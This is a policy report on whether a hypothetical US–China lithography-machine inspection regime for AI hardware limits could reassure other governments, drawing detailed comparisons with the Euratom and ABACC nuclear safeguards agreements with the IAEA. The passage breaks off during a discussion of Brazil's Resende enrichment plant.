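# Whether a bilateral US–China lithography regime would reassure allies and third countries

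## What would a US–China lithography regime check, and who else would rely on it?

A US–China lithography regime is a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare their lithography machines (the tools that print circuit patterns on silicon), inspect each other's machines and report whether both sides keep to agreed limits. The two governments would use it to verify a wider agreement on AI hardware. Advanced AI systems run on very large numbers of specialised chips, and a government that wants to know how many chips a rival can make would find it easier to count the machines than the chips. This is because the most advanced machines are about the size of a bus and nearly all come from a single company, whereas an AI chip fits in a coat pocket.

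No US–China lithography regime exists. If one did, its findings would matter to many governments that had not signed it: those whose companies build the machines, those whose factories compete with Chinese and American ones, and those that want limits on AI to hold. These governments would send no inspectors and would at most receive a statement from two rivals that each had inspected the other's machines and found nothing wrong.

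### What the machines do

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips layer by layer on a disc of silicon, the wafer. For each layer a lithography machine projects a shrunken image of the circuit onto a light-sensitive coating, and other tools then etch the pattern into the material beneath. The finest pattern a machine can print in one exposure follows roughly from a short formula:

half-pitch ≈ k₁ × λ / NA

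Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25. Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and put a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. Their limit is therefore about 36 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, and with an NA of 0.33 their theoretical limit is about 10. (Names such as "7-nanometre chip" are labels for a generation of technology and do not give the size of anything on the chip.)

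EUV light is hard to make and steer. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describe machines that make the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser. The machines steer it with mirrors instead of lenses because almost every material absorbs it. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million.

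A fab without EUV machines can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer two to four times with an immersion DUV machine, which is called multi-patterning. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was selling 7-nanometre chips made this way in 2022. The method takes more machine time and spoils more wafers. A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese fabs spend one and a half to two times as many immersion-machine hours on each wafer as TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, does with EUV. It estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields (the share of chips that work) as low as 20 percent. Fedasiuk and Torres, who made these estimates, argue for tighter export controls, so they have a reason to stress what the older machines can do, and their capacity estimates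 are less firm than their shipment figures.

ASML, a Dutch company, makes every EUV machine on the market and accounts for about 90 percent of immersion DUV shipments. Two Japanese companies also make DUV machines. Nikon sells immersion machines, and Canon makes simpler tools for less demanding layers. Chinese firms have built an immersion machine that SMIC has tested, but they are far behind ASML in commercial production.

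The Dutch government has barred EUV exports to China since 2019, so the EUV machines ASML has sold are elsewhere, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, with smaller numbers in the United States, Japan and Europe. China's fleet consists of several hundred immersion DUV machines, many of them recent. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024, about 90 of them to Chinese buyers, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

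### How a regime would work

The two governments would first have to agree on a limit, such as a cap on the number of machines, a ban on using certain machines to print AI chips, or a ceiling on output. A regime modeled on the usual arms-control inspections would then run as follows.

1. Each government declares its machines, giving the model, serial number, owner and building, and whether the machine is running, in storage or scrapped. It also declares what each machine is for.
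2. Inspectors from the other side visit every declared machine and tag it with a seal that nobody can move to another machine without leaving traces. They might also fit a counter that records exposures.
3. The inspectors come back, on a schedule or at short notice. They check the tags and compare the machine's logs with the declaration.
4. Where something does not fit, the two governments discuss it in a joint commission. A broken seal may be a sign of cheating, or a repair crew may have been careless.
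5. The two sides report. They might inform only each other, publish one sentence saying that they found no violation (a clean report), or publish the counts together with the questions they could not settle.

Outsiders would see nothing until the last step, and then only what the two governments chose to publish. The fourth step should worry them most, because a joint commission has to decide which explanations are good enough, and two governments that want to avoid a dispute can both accept a poor one.

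Nuclear inspection is the usual comparison, because other governments already rely on inspectorates that states set up to check themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, through safeguards such as accounting, measurements, seals, cameras and visits. Two regional inspectorates work alongside it. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, checks civil nuclear material in its member states. ABACC, which Brazil and Argentina founded in 1991 after decades of rivalry, sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, so it is the closest in form to the lithography regime. But governments elsewhere do not have to rely on either body alone, because the IAEA also inspects in both regions and draws its own conclusions. Chipmaking has no international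 inspectorate like the IAEA. It also has no equivalent of enriched uranium, which inspectors can analyze to learn what it could be used for. The same immersion machine can print phone chips one week and AI chips the next.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By early December 2026 the US and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but not to inspect anything.

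American and Chinese officials first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington, mainly because generalist diplomats ran it without the agencies that had technical knowledge and authority. Trump and Xi took up AI again in Beijing in May 2026. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

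It is unclear whether the next round of that dialogue took place. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the American text as promising an exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026". On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio mentioned technical-level conversations but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met on 19 November. Five days later a Chinese-language commentary, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described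 the round as scheduled for that month.

The Shenzhen meeting did produce one statement, on military AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is one participant's description of a conversation, and it gives an inspector little to check. On the day of the meeting, the two presidents also disagreed sharply about whether AI needs global rules, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

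An incident channel is easier to agree on than a regime that puts inspectors inside fabs, because it carries only what one government decides to tell the other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that the two sides need only admit that they share vulnerabilities, and do not have to trust each other first. Hardware has so far been left out of the negotiations. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the September talks did not cover chip export controls. The Asia Society briefing, which predates the September agreement, expected one to two years of work to produce a loose set of technical exchanges and confidence-building measures rather than a single arms-control treaty. A lithography regime would probably take longer.

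### What an outsider may want to know

If the regime issued its first clean report, what an outsider could conclude from it would depend on what they were worried about.

The simplest worry is that China or the United States uses declared machines for something the agreement forbids. Inspectors with good access to logs and wafers could learn a good deal about this, but a rough calculation shows that counting machines would not be enough. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the 90 or so immersion machines Chinese firms bought in 2024 could support several million wafers of the 7-nanometre class a year. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, wants 1.6 million logic dies (the individual pieces of silicon that do the computing) in 2026. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of the largest size a machine can print in one exposure. If only a fifth of them work, each wafer yields 12,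 and Huawei needs about 133,000 wafers. Reading "several million" cautiously as two million, each machine handles about 22,000 wafers a year, so six machines running without stopping would be enough. Doubling that to allow for downtime gives around a dozen, from a fleet of several hundred that spends most of its time on other products. A cap on the number of machines would therefore have to be extremely low to limit AI chip production, unless inspectors could also see what each machine was printing.

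The same arithmetic makes hidden machines a serious concern. A dozen undeclared ones could supply a large AI-chip programme, and inspectors who visit only declared buildings would miss them. For decades the IAEA concentrated on nuclear material that states had declared. It gained wider powers to look for undeclared activities only in the 1990s, through an agreement known as the Additional Protocol. Lithography inspectors would have some clues, because a hidden fab needs etching tools, pure water, a great deal of electricity and trained staff, and the machines themselves need specialised maintenance about every six months. ASML also knows which machines it has sold, but nobody outside China has a comparable list of those that Chinese firms build for themselves, and that gap will widen as those firms improve.

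An outsider may also fear that the two powers have traded away its interests, which inspections could not rule out. Every machine could be where it was declared to be, and the United States could still have agreed in exchange to, say, change its export controls in a way that hurts Dutch or Korean firms, or soften its line on Taiwan. There is no evidence of such a bargain, but the setting explains why somebody might suspect one. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the September AI dialogue as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, and Bessent leads the American side of both. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the leaders to meet again in Miami in December. A Council on Foreign Relations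 analysis of the May summit did find that the new Board of Trade seemed to leave Taiwan, advanced semiconductors and export controls outside the bargaining. But a lithography regime would make at least one of those subjects part of the negotiations.

### Who the outsiders are

Governments would come to the report with very different knowledge of their own, depending on their place in the industry.

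The Netherlands and Japan supply the machines and have sales records. ASML's engineers also often do the maintenance on site in China, so the Dutch could compare a Chinese declaration with what ASML knows. They also have money at stake, since Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of ASML's immersion sales in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute wants Washington to press the Dutch to stop servicing the more capable machines in China. Whatever its merits as an export control, ending that service would deprive outsiders of their best-informed source of information.

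Taiwan and South Korea host the largest fleets of EUV machines. TSMC makes most of the chips that American AI companies use, mostly in Taiwan. Inspectors who checked only machines on American and Chinese soil would therefore count China's capacity but miss most of America's, and Beijing would have good reason to object. Taiwan and South Korea would face inspections under an agreement they had no part in making if the regime covered their machines too.

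Their companies also own fabs in the United States and China. TSMC has plants in Nanjing and Arizona, Samsung in Xi'an and Texas, and SK Hynix in Wuxi. Under mutual inspection, American officials would enter Korean-owned plants in China, and Chinese officials would enter a Taiwanese company's most advanced plant in the United States. The owners would want to know whether the inspectors had found cheating and what they had learned about the companies' production methods.

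Most other countries make no lithography machines and own no advanced fabs. The regime would verify an agreement to limit AI hardware, and if those limits are supposed to make everyone safer, these countries want them to hold. They have no sales records or service engineers, and few have intelligence agencies that could find a hidden fab. Unless an ally shared what it knew, they would have to rely on the published report alone.

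## How do ABACC and Euratom answer to outsiders?

ABACC already publishes the kind of report that a lithography regime might publish. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) states that the agency's secretariat, made up of six Argentines and six Brazilians, found no evidence that either country had broken its promise to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. If outsiders had only this report to rely on, a government such as Chile's or Japan's would have to take two former rivals' word about each other, as it would with a US–China report that found no violations.

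ABACC and Euratom work under agreements with the IAEA, whose members include most of the world's governments. These agreements set what IAEA inspectors may look at, how often they may visit, and what the IAEA can do if it is not satisfied. Critics say that the members of regional inspectorates are inspecting themselves. How far the IAEA makes up for that depends on a few clauses that differ between the two agreements.

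### The Euratom agreement

Seven states without nuclear weapons, among them the Netherlands, West Germany and Italy, signed an agreement with Euratom and the IAEA in April 1973, usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/193 (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany*, 1973). All seven had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges such states to accept IAEA safeguards. Euratom's own officials already inspected nuclear plants in the Community, and nobody wanted two full sets of inspections. But according to the preamble, the IAEA still had to assure the rest of the world that safeguards in these countries were effective.

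Under the compromise in Article 3(b), the IAEA must verify the findings of Euratom's system by means that include "independent measurements and observations". It must also take account of how effective Euratom's system is, so good regional inspection reduces the IAEA's share of the work. IAEA inspectors may read a plant's records, measure nuclear material, check the instruments, obtain duplicate samples and use their own equipment. On a routine visit they may go only to "strategic points", places the parties have chosen beforehand because measurements there are enough to follow the material through the plant. If the IAEA thinks it is learning too little, it can ask for a special inspection, but it must consult Euratom first and needs Euratom's agreement to enter anywhere else.

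Articles 18 and 19 cover what happens when this fails. The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member governments, can call on Euratom or one of its states to take an "essential and urgent" step without delay, even while the parties are still arguing about it. If the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, it can report this to all IAEA members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. It does not have to show that anyone diverted material, but it must first give the state or Euratom every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Article 22 sends most disputes to arbitration but exempts this finding, so neither the state nor Euratom can ask arbitrators to overturn it.

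Countries outside a lithography regime would have no equivalent of Article 19, and might never learn if American inspectors could not account for a dozen Chinese machines.

A protocol to the agreement limits the IAEA's day-to-day work. Under Article 14, IAEA inspectors carry out their inspections at the same time as Euratom's and attend only some of Euratom's inspections. They observe the Euratom inspectors wherever that is enough for the IAEA's purposes. They can do more if the detailed arrangements for the plant provide for it, or if an essential and urgent need arises that nobody could have foreseen.

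Observing Euratom's inspections gives the IAEA limited evidence. An observer can see whether a Euratom inspector picks the right fuel rod, follows the procedure and writes down the number on the display. It is harder to tell whether that number is right, because it comes from an instrument that somebody else owns and maintains. The agreement also allows IAEA inspectors to watch the calibration, which helps, but an inspector who brings a second instrument is much better able to tell if the first one is wrong.

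The agreement also limits the amount of inspecting. Article 80 sets a yearly ceiling on routine inspection for each large plant, in inspector-days. For a reactor the ceiling is 50. For a plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched to more than 5 percent, it is

30 × √E

where E is the plant's inventory or its yearly throughput, whichever is larger. For plutonium, E is simply the weight in kilograms. A plant that handles 400 kilograms of plutonium a year can therefore receive up to 600 inspector-days, and one that handles four times as much can receive only twice as many. (No such plant has a ceiling below 450.)

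Under Protocol Articles 11 to 13, the IAEA and Euratom then agree on a figure for each plant within these ceilings, taking into account how much Euratom inspects. This figure is normally the "actual maximum" for the IAEA, but it applies only while Euratom keeps sending its reports and doing its own inspections. If the IAEA thinks Euratom has stopped doing this, a joint liaison committee meets to discuss what to do and may propose a new figure.

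Protocol Articles 21 and 22 cover the documents and samples the IAEA can take away. Euratom gives the IAEA its working papers for inspections that IAEA inspectors attended, and its finished reports for all the others. The two organisations normally take their samples together, from the same randomly selected batches. Random selection prevents an operator from preparing a few good batches for the inspectors. The IAEA can sample separately only where the two have agreed in advance to do this to keep the IAEA's effort low.

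### The New Partnership Approach

Having IAEA inspectors observe Euratom inspectors was expensive, because an observer has to stay as long as the person at the instrument, so both organisations paid for one measurement. At some types of plant they used joint teams instead, which were no cheaper. *Safeguards in the European Union*, a 1995 paper by two IAEA safeguards officials, Thorstensen and Chitumbo, reports that the IAEA had been spending 450 inspector-days a year at one uranium fuel plant where it observed Euratom's inspectors, and 650 and 400 at two plutonium fuel plants where it used joint teams. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples in Euratom countries. Euratom presumably took at least as many, and about half of the combined total would have been enough. The two organisations were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

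In April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, and his counterpart at the European Commission signed the New Partnership Approach, which largely ended observation and joint teams. Its main principle was "one job, one person", meaning that a single inspector from either organisation carries out a task and quality controls allow the other organisation to use the result. The organisations also agreed to share laboratories, replace inspectors with equipment where they could, and train inspectors and develop instruments together.

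The IAEA's effort in these countries fell from about 3,000 inspector-days a year to about 1,200, although part of the drop came because two large facilities closed. At one uranium fuel plant in Germany, it fell from 450 to 65. The IAEA used some of the time saved for inspections in the new states of the former Soviet Union.

Some IAEA members might have suspected that their agency was handing its job to Euratom. Blix told the Board in June 1992 that members would accept a partnership, but not arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks". The IAEA would still need access to all necessary information and would draw its own conclusions.

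It is harder to judge whether the IAEA kept that independence in practice. Under the scheme for ordinary reactors, one inspector from either the IAEA or Euratom could make the quarterly visits between annual stocktakings. When no IAEA inspector was present, the agency would rely on sealed surveillance units. Euratom could install and remove these units, and other devices recorded where it had done so. Staff of both organisations then reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg. The recordings may well be better evidence than an observer's notes, as long as nobody can tamper with the units. When Thorstensen and Chitumbo wrote, the two organisations were still developing a tamper-indicating device for one of the systems. Both men worked for the IAEA and were describing its own reform, so their counts of inspector-days are more reliable than their view that verification remained effective.

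A lithography regime that fitted exposure counters to machines would face the same problem. An outside body could do without its own inspectors on most visits only if it could check that the counters were genuine and nobody had tampered with them.

### The ABACC agreement

Brazil and Argentina first planned purely bilateral inspections, which would have been even closer to a US–China lithography regime. In *Afternoon Session*, a talk from the mid-1990s, ABACC official Marco Marzo recalled that from July or August 1990 until November, the two countries' experts expected each national nuclear commission to inspect the other country. They had heard nothing about a joint agency or the IAEA. In January 1991 the two sides exchanged lists of their facilities and nuclear material, and they began inspecting each other before they had signed a treaty. Their governments founded ABACC in July 1991 and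 signed an agreement with the IAEA that December. The agreement, which the Centre for International Law publishes as *1991 Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (INFCIRC/435), took effect in March 1994.

ABACC kept the original idea of cross-inspection. Each government nominates inspectors who work in its nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them in for particular missions, whereas Euratom's inspectors are permanent staff. ABACC says it had 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines on its list at the end of 2024 and used about half of them during the year. In the talk, Marzo said the agency tries to send them in pairs, with one expert in safeguards and one in the type of plant being inspected. The safeguards expert concentrates on the books and the measurements, while the plant expert, who may run a similar plant at home, is more likely to notice an undeclared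 change to the design.

A lithography regime would benefit from the same pairing, since an engineer who runs immersion machines at SMIC would understand an American fab much better than a diplomat would. Chipmakers would probably object for that reason.

ABACC also has more layers than Euratom. European operators declare their plants' technical characteristics directly to Euratom, now under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974* (2025), while operators in Argentina and Brazil deal with ABACC through a national authority. But the ABACC agreement covers "all nuclear activities", including military ones, whereas the Euratom agreement covers only peaceful ones. Marzo described making unannounced inspections of an enrichment plant on a Brazilian navy base, where military secrets and the chain of command caused many practical difficulties.

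The core of INFCIRC/435 is nearly the same as that of the Euratom agreement. In both, the IAEA verifies the regional system's findings, partly with its own measurements, and the Board can demand action and report that the IAEA cannot verify. Both also set the same ceilings on routine inspection. The differences are in the protocols. The INFCIRC/435 protocol begins with the principle that ABACC and the IAEA each need to reach independent conclusions, which the Euratom protocol does not include.

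Under Article 4 of the Protocol, ABACC and the IAEA each examine a plant's design information separately. Under Articles 12 and 13, the IAEA's inspection effort takes account of ABACC's inspections, much as in Europe, but the agreed figure is the "actual inspection effort", without the word "maximum". Article 16 requires ABACC to send the IAEA its report on every inspection under the agreement. Under Article 17, the two organisations take samples together from the same randomly selected items, except where ABACC doesn't need any.

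| | Euratom, INFCIRC/193 | ABACC, INFCIRC/435 |
|---|---|---|
| Regional inspectors | Officials of the European Community | Argentines in Brazil, Brazilians in Argentina |
| Design information | IAEA and Euratom examine it together and record agreed results (Protocol 3) | Each organisation examines it (Protocol 4) |
| Routine inspections | IAEA observes Euratom's inspectors where that is enough (Protocol 14) | No observation clause; the two work jointly where feasible (Protocol 1) |
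| Agreed IAEA effort | An "actual maximum" in normal conditions (Protocol 13) | The "actual inspection effort" in normal conditions (Protocol 13) |
| Inspection records | Working papers if the IAEA attended, reports if it did not (Protocol 21) | Reports on all inspections (Protocol 16) |
| Samples | Same batches, taken together, with separate IAEA sampling only by prior agreement (Protocol 22) | Same items, taken together, unless ABACC needs none (Protocol 17) |
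| If the IAEA cannot verify | Board can demand action or report to the UN (Articles 18, 19) | Board can demand action or report to the UN (Articles 14, 15) |

On paper, the IAEA is more able to disagree with ABACC than with Euratom. To contradict a regional inspectorate, it needs evidence that the inspectorate did not produce, and only the Euratom protocol steers it towards observing the inspectorate's work. Examining the designs separately also helps, because having to record an agreed result puts pressure on the more doubtful organisation to give way before any inspection has taken place. The missing "maximum" probably matters less, because the same ceilings apply in both regions. In one respect Euratom has to give the IAEA more, since working papers are closer to the raw evidence than a finished report is.

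The gap is smaller in practice. The New Partnership Approach ended the observation regime, though the clause it was based on is still in the 1973 text. ABACC can also claim any concession the IAEA makes to Euratom, because Article 2 of its protocol entitles it to treatment no less favourable than that of any regional system with comparable independence and technical effectiveness.

Independent verification also led to duplicated work in South America. Marzo complained that five or six inspectors might turn up at a tiny laboratory that held a few kilograms of uranium, and that ABACC and the IAEA each put their own seal on the same container. He thought the IAEA was wary of coordinating with ABACC because of its difficult years with Euratom. He also pointed out a tension in the agreement, which requires the IAEA to avoid duplicating ABACC's work but still reach its own conclusions.

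Relations have since become much closer. Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues report in *30 years of ABACC* that by 2021 the two agencies had drawn up about forty sets of procedures for using equipment jointly. The agencies also plan their equipment purchases together. A committee of the two agencies and both governments reviews how the arrangement is working, and ABACC hosted the committee's latest meeting in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026.

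### One inspection, from the plant's books to Vienna

The easiest way to see what access the IAEA has is to follow one routine inspection, for example at a Brazilian plant that makes reactor fuel. The outline of the inspection comes from Marzo and colleagues and from an overview of ABACC by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit.

1. The operator records the uranium that enters and leaves the plant. Reports based on these records go to the Brazilian authority, which passes them to ABACC. ABACC checks them, keeps central accounts for both countries and sends the IAEA a monthly report of changes. At this point the IAEA has seen figures that have passed through three sets of hands, and no raw evidence.

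2. ABACC calls two Argentine inspectors to its headquarters in Rio. Its staff tell them about any open questions from earlier visits and give them working papers, seals, sampling flasks and instruments. The IAEA names its own inspectors for the visit. It normally has to give a plant of this type a week's notice, but it can make some of its routine inspections unannounced.

3. At the plant, the inspectors compare the operator's records with the reports. The IAEA's inspector can read the records directly, which is the first raw evidence that anyone from outside the two countries sees. Brazilian officials and ABACC's inspectors have a right to accompany the IAEA's, as long as they don't delay or obstruct them.

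4. The inspectors count and identify items, weigh some of them and measure their radiation. The IAEA can take its own measurements here, so this is raw evidence too, and it no longer depends on the operator's records.

5. They take samples from randomly selected items. The IAEA gets its share and can have it analysed separately. This is probably the strongest evidence it collects, because a laboratory can measure how enriched the uranium is without relying on anything the operator wrote down.

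6. They check the seals and review the camera recordings, which show whether anyone moved material between visits. This is also raw evidence, but it often comes from shared equipment. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries in 2024, so the IAEA has to be sure that it can trust cameras that belong to somebody else.

7. The Argentine inspectors write a report with their own conclusions, and ABACC's staff evaluate it and inform the Brazilian authority. ABACC's secretariat takes any anomaly to a commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians. The IAEA receives the inspection report, which is another organisation's interpretation of the evidence, and can compare it with what its own inspector brought back.

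8. The IAEA draws up a balance for the plant and sends ABACC its conclusions. It then combines the results from Brazil's facilities into a conclusion about the country for the year.

The balance in the last step is a subtraction:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock

Suppose a plant started the year with 20,000 kilograms of uranium, received 100,000 and shipped 99,000. Its books show 21,000 kilograms, but inspectors find 20,970. The missing 30 kilograms may be in the pipes, or the gap may be only measurement error. A 30-kilogram difference means little if the measurements are accurate to within 60 kilograms in total, but someone has to explain it if they are accurate to within 10. In its technical conclusion under the Euratom agreement, the IAEA likewise reports the amount unaccounted for and the limits of accuracy.

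The IAEA's inspector is present for steps 3 to 6 only if the IAEA takes part in the visit. Marzo (2025) told diplomats that ABACC had carried out most of its inspections with the IAEA. For the other inspections, the IAEA has ABACC's report and whatever its equipment recorded.

A US–China regime would have steps much like the first seven, but no outsiders would be present at any of them. The balance would be harder to copy. Inspectors could compare the exposures a machine logged with the wafers the fab finished, but this would not show what was on the wafers.

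### What other governments receive

None of the raw evidence goes to other governments. Under Article 6 of INFCIRC/193, the IAEA may not publish what it learns or pass it on to any state, organisation or person. It may give specific information to its Board of Governors, and to staff who need it for their work, but only as far as its duties require. It may publish summaries about nuclear material if the Board decides to and the states concerned or Euratom agree. Article 5 of the ABACC agreement has almost the same rules. The IAEA reports its results and conclusions to Euratom and ABACC, so the inspected side is better informed than outsiders.

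This secrecy protects companies as well as governments. Euratom can insist that the IAEA read especially sensitive design information on Euratom's premises and leave it there. A state can also ask for a separate accounting area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out. Fab owners would want similar rules, and the existing rules have long been used in industrial plants.

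Each year, other governments get the IAEA's conclusion about each state, in standard wording. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states (Energy Jobline, 2025), which means that it had also looked for undeclared material and found no sign of any. For most others, it concluded only that *declared* material had remained in peaceful activities. Argentina and Brazil were in this second group because they had not accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access. Other governments never see the measurements, but they can tell from these reports how much the IAEA was able to check.

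Outsiders can also tell when the IAEA could not reach a conclusion. In its report for 2025, the IAEA was unable to draw any conclusion about nuclear material that Iran had earlier declared at several facilities. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) responded in June 2026 by calling on Iran to return to full compliance because the IAEA could not verify the material's status, even though it had not caught Iran moving the material. The IAEA says it also no longer draws conclusions for states that keep an outdated protocol for holders of very little nuclear material, and that there were still 15 such states at the end of 2024.

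The two parties to a lithography regime could copy this practice even if they excluded outsiders. They could publish "no violation found" and "unable to verify" as separate results, and say whether they had looked for undeclared machines. But they would decide for themselves when to admit that they could not verify something, whereas in the nuclear case the IAEA decides.

Outsiders never see the data, so they depend on the inspectors who do, and the inspected side has a say in who those inspectors are. Under Article 9 of the Euratom agreement, the IAEA needs the consent of Euratom and the states before it can assign an inspector to them. It must give each candidate's name, nationality and qualifications. Euratom can object then or later, and the article does not require a reason. The IAEA must then propose someone else. Argentina and Brazil have the same right under Article 8 of their agreement.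 A state could use this right to keep out a spy, but also an unusually good inspector or anyone from a country it dislikes. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the Board, but the agreements provide no other remedy.

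## Have regional inspectorates been lenient with their own members?

Argentina, Brazil and the Euratom states can refuse IAEA inspectors they object to, but regional inspectors still inspect their facilities. If those regional inspectors are strict, the right of refusal does little harm. Critics have doubted their strictness since Euratom was founded in 1958, and would have the same doubt about Americans and Chinese who certified each other's lithography machines.

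### The charge of self-inspection

Sterling Cole, an American who was the IAEA's first director general, objected to regional self-inspection as early as 1958, when the United States was preparing a joint nuclear power programme with Euratom. In nuclear deals with single countries, the United States generally kept the right to see any place and any records its inspectors needed, but the Euratom deal left inspection to Euratom. Cole argued that this "self-inspection" undermined the IAEA's central purpose and set an impossible precedent, because other regions would soon demand the same and a "Latinatom" would follow.

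Cole wrote to President Eisenhower in May 1958, and lost. Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, were deeply committed to supranational institutions in Western Europe. American officials added some hortatory language to the agreement to ease the conflict with the IAEA, according to Kratzer, in *IAEA Safeguards*, but Euratom kept its right. Cole's case also had a practical weakness. David Fischer, a former assistant director general of the IAEA, recalls that the agency had no safeguards in 1957 or for several years afterwards, while Euratom had managed to draw up a system. (A Latinatom of sorts did appear in 1991, but ABACC's members accepted IAEA inspection as well.)

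The Soviet Union took up the charge of leniency in the 1960s, during negotiations over Article III, the safeguards article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Bunn (2006), who negotiated the article for the United States, writes in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* that Moscow insisted on IAEA inspection in every Euratom country except France, which it accepted as a nuclear-weapon state. West Germany and Italy objected, partly because some IAEA inspectors might be Soviet citizens. The Soviet Union meanwhile refused inspection of even its civil plants.

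An official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency proposed that the IAEA check the work of Euratom's inspectors from time to time, as outside accountants check a company's bookkeepers. Companies hire outside accountants even when they trust their bookkeepers, so Euratom's members could have accepted this without admitting that their inspectors were lenient. West Germany and Italy still refused, and the American draft treaty of 1966 left out inspection. Bunn and a Soviet diplomat, Roland Timerbaev, then discussed the problem on walks near Geneva and helped work out a text that neither government had authorised. Each delegation told its government that the other side had drafted it. The final version let states conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", so Euratom's members could negotiate as a group although the treaty did not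 name Euratom.

Those members then put off ratifying the treaty until they knew what inspection would involve. According to Fischer's history of the IAEA, their delegations used the delay in 1970 and 1971 to get the IAEA's routine inspections restricted to strategic points and to nuclear material, excluding plant and equipment. The previous system had put no such limit on where inspectors could go inside a plant. Euratom's ministers also told their negotiators to propose that Euratom apply the treaty's safeguards itself, while the IAEA made only "spot checks". The IAEA refused. Under the compromise, each organisation applied its own safeguards, and Euratom's inspectors spent more days at every plant than the IAEA's. IAEA negotiators maintained that the special arrangements for Euratom and Japan were made for purely technical reasons. Fischer calls this "a convenient fiction", because West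 Germany and Japan would not have ratified without them.

Fischer worked for the IAEA, which made concessions in these talks. He describes governments restricting outside inspectors, which does not show that Euratom's own inspectors were lenient. If they were, though, the restrictions left the IAEA with fewer ways to notice.

### Four complaints in one word

Cole and the Soviet negotiators could object only in principle, because Euratom had little or no record to examine. It now has one of more than sixty years, and ABACC one of more than thirty. To judge them, it helps to separate four complaints that the word "lenient" can cover:

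- **Overlooking faults.** Inspectors notice a broken seal or an unrecorded transfer and leave it out of their report, or they don't look hard enough to notice it.
- **Sparing a fellow member.** Inspectors report the fault, and the people above them decide not to act, or act late and mildly.
- **Too few resources.** The inspectorate lacks the staff or instruments to do the job properly.
- **Too narrow a mandate.** Inspectors are strict wherever they may go, but the forbidden activity is somewhere else.

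### ABACC's record

Marzo told diplomats in New York in April 2025 that ABACC had carried out more than 3,500 inspections, more than 350 of them unannounced. That is about a hundred inspections a year. On an average day, three or four of its inspectors are on a mission. If that average covers the whole year, that is 1,100 to 1,500 inspector-days a year for two countries with a modest number of plants.

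The agency has never announced that either country diverted nuclear material. Unlike Euratom, it has published no series of decisions against plant operators, so outsiders can count its inspections but learn little about the faults inspectors found.

The best-known dispute over access was between Brazil and the IAEA. Brazil had put panels around the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende, and in 2004 it refused to let IAEA inspectors look behind them, saying it was protecting its own technology. After months of talks, the two sides agreed on a way to verify the plant without a full view of the centrifuges.

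Inspectors can learn a good deal without that view, because the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant has to come out again:

F × x_F = P × x_P + T × x_T

F, P and T are the weights of uranium in the feed, the product and the waste (the "tails"), and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that material. If a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, at 0.711 percent, and makes a product of 4 percent and tails of 0.3 percent, it should end up with about 111 kilograms of product and 889 of tails. Inspectors can weigh the cylinders and sample the gas to check whether the amounts match. They cannot easily judge from outside the panels how much the machines could enrich, and so whether someone could have run undeclared uranium through them between visits.

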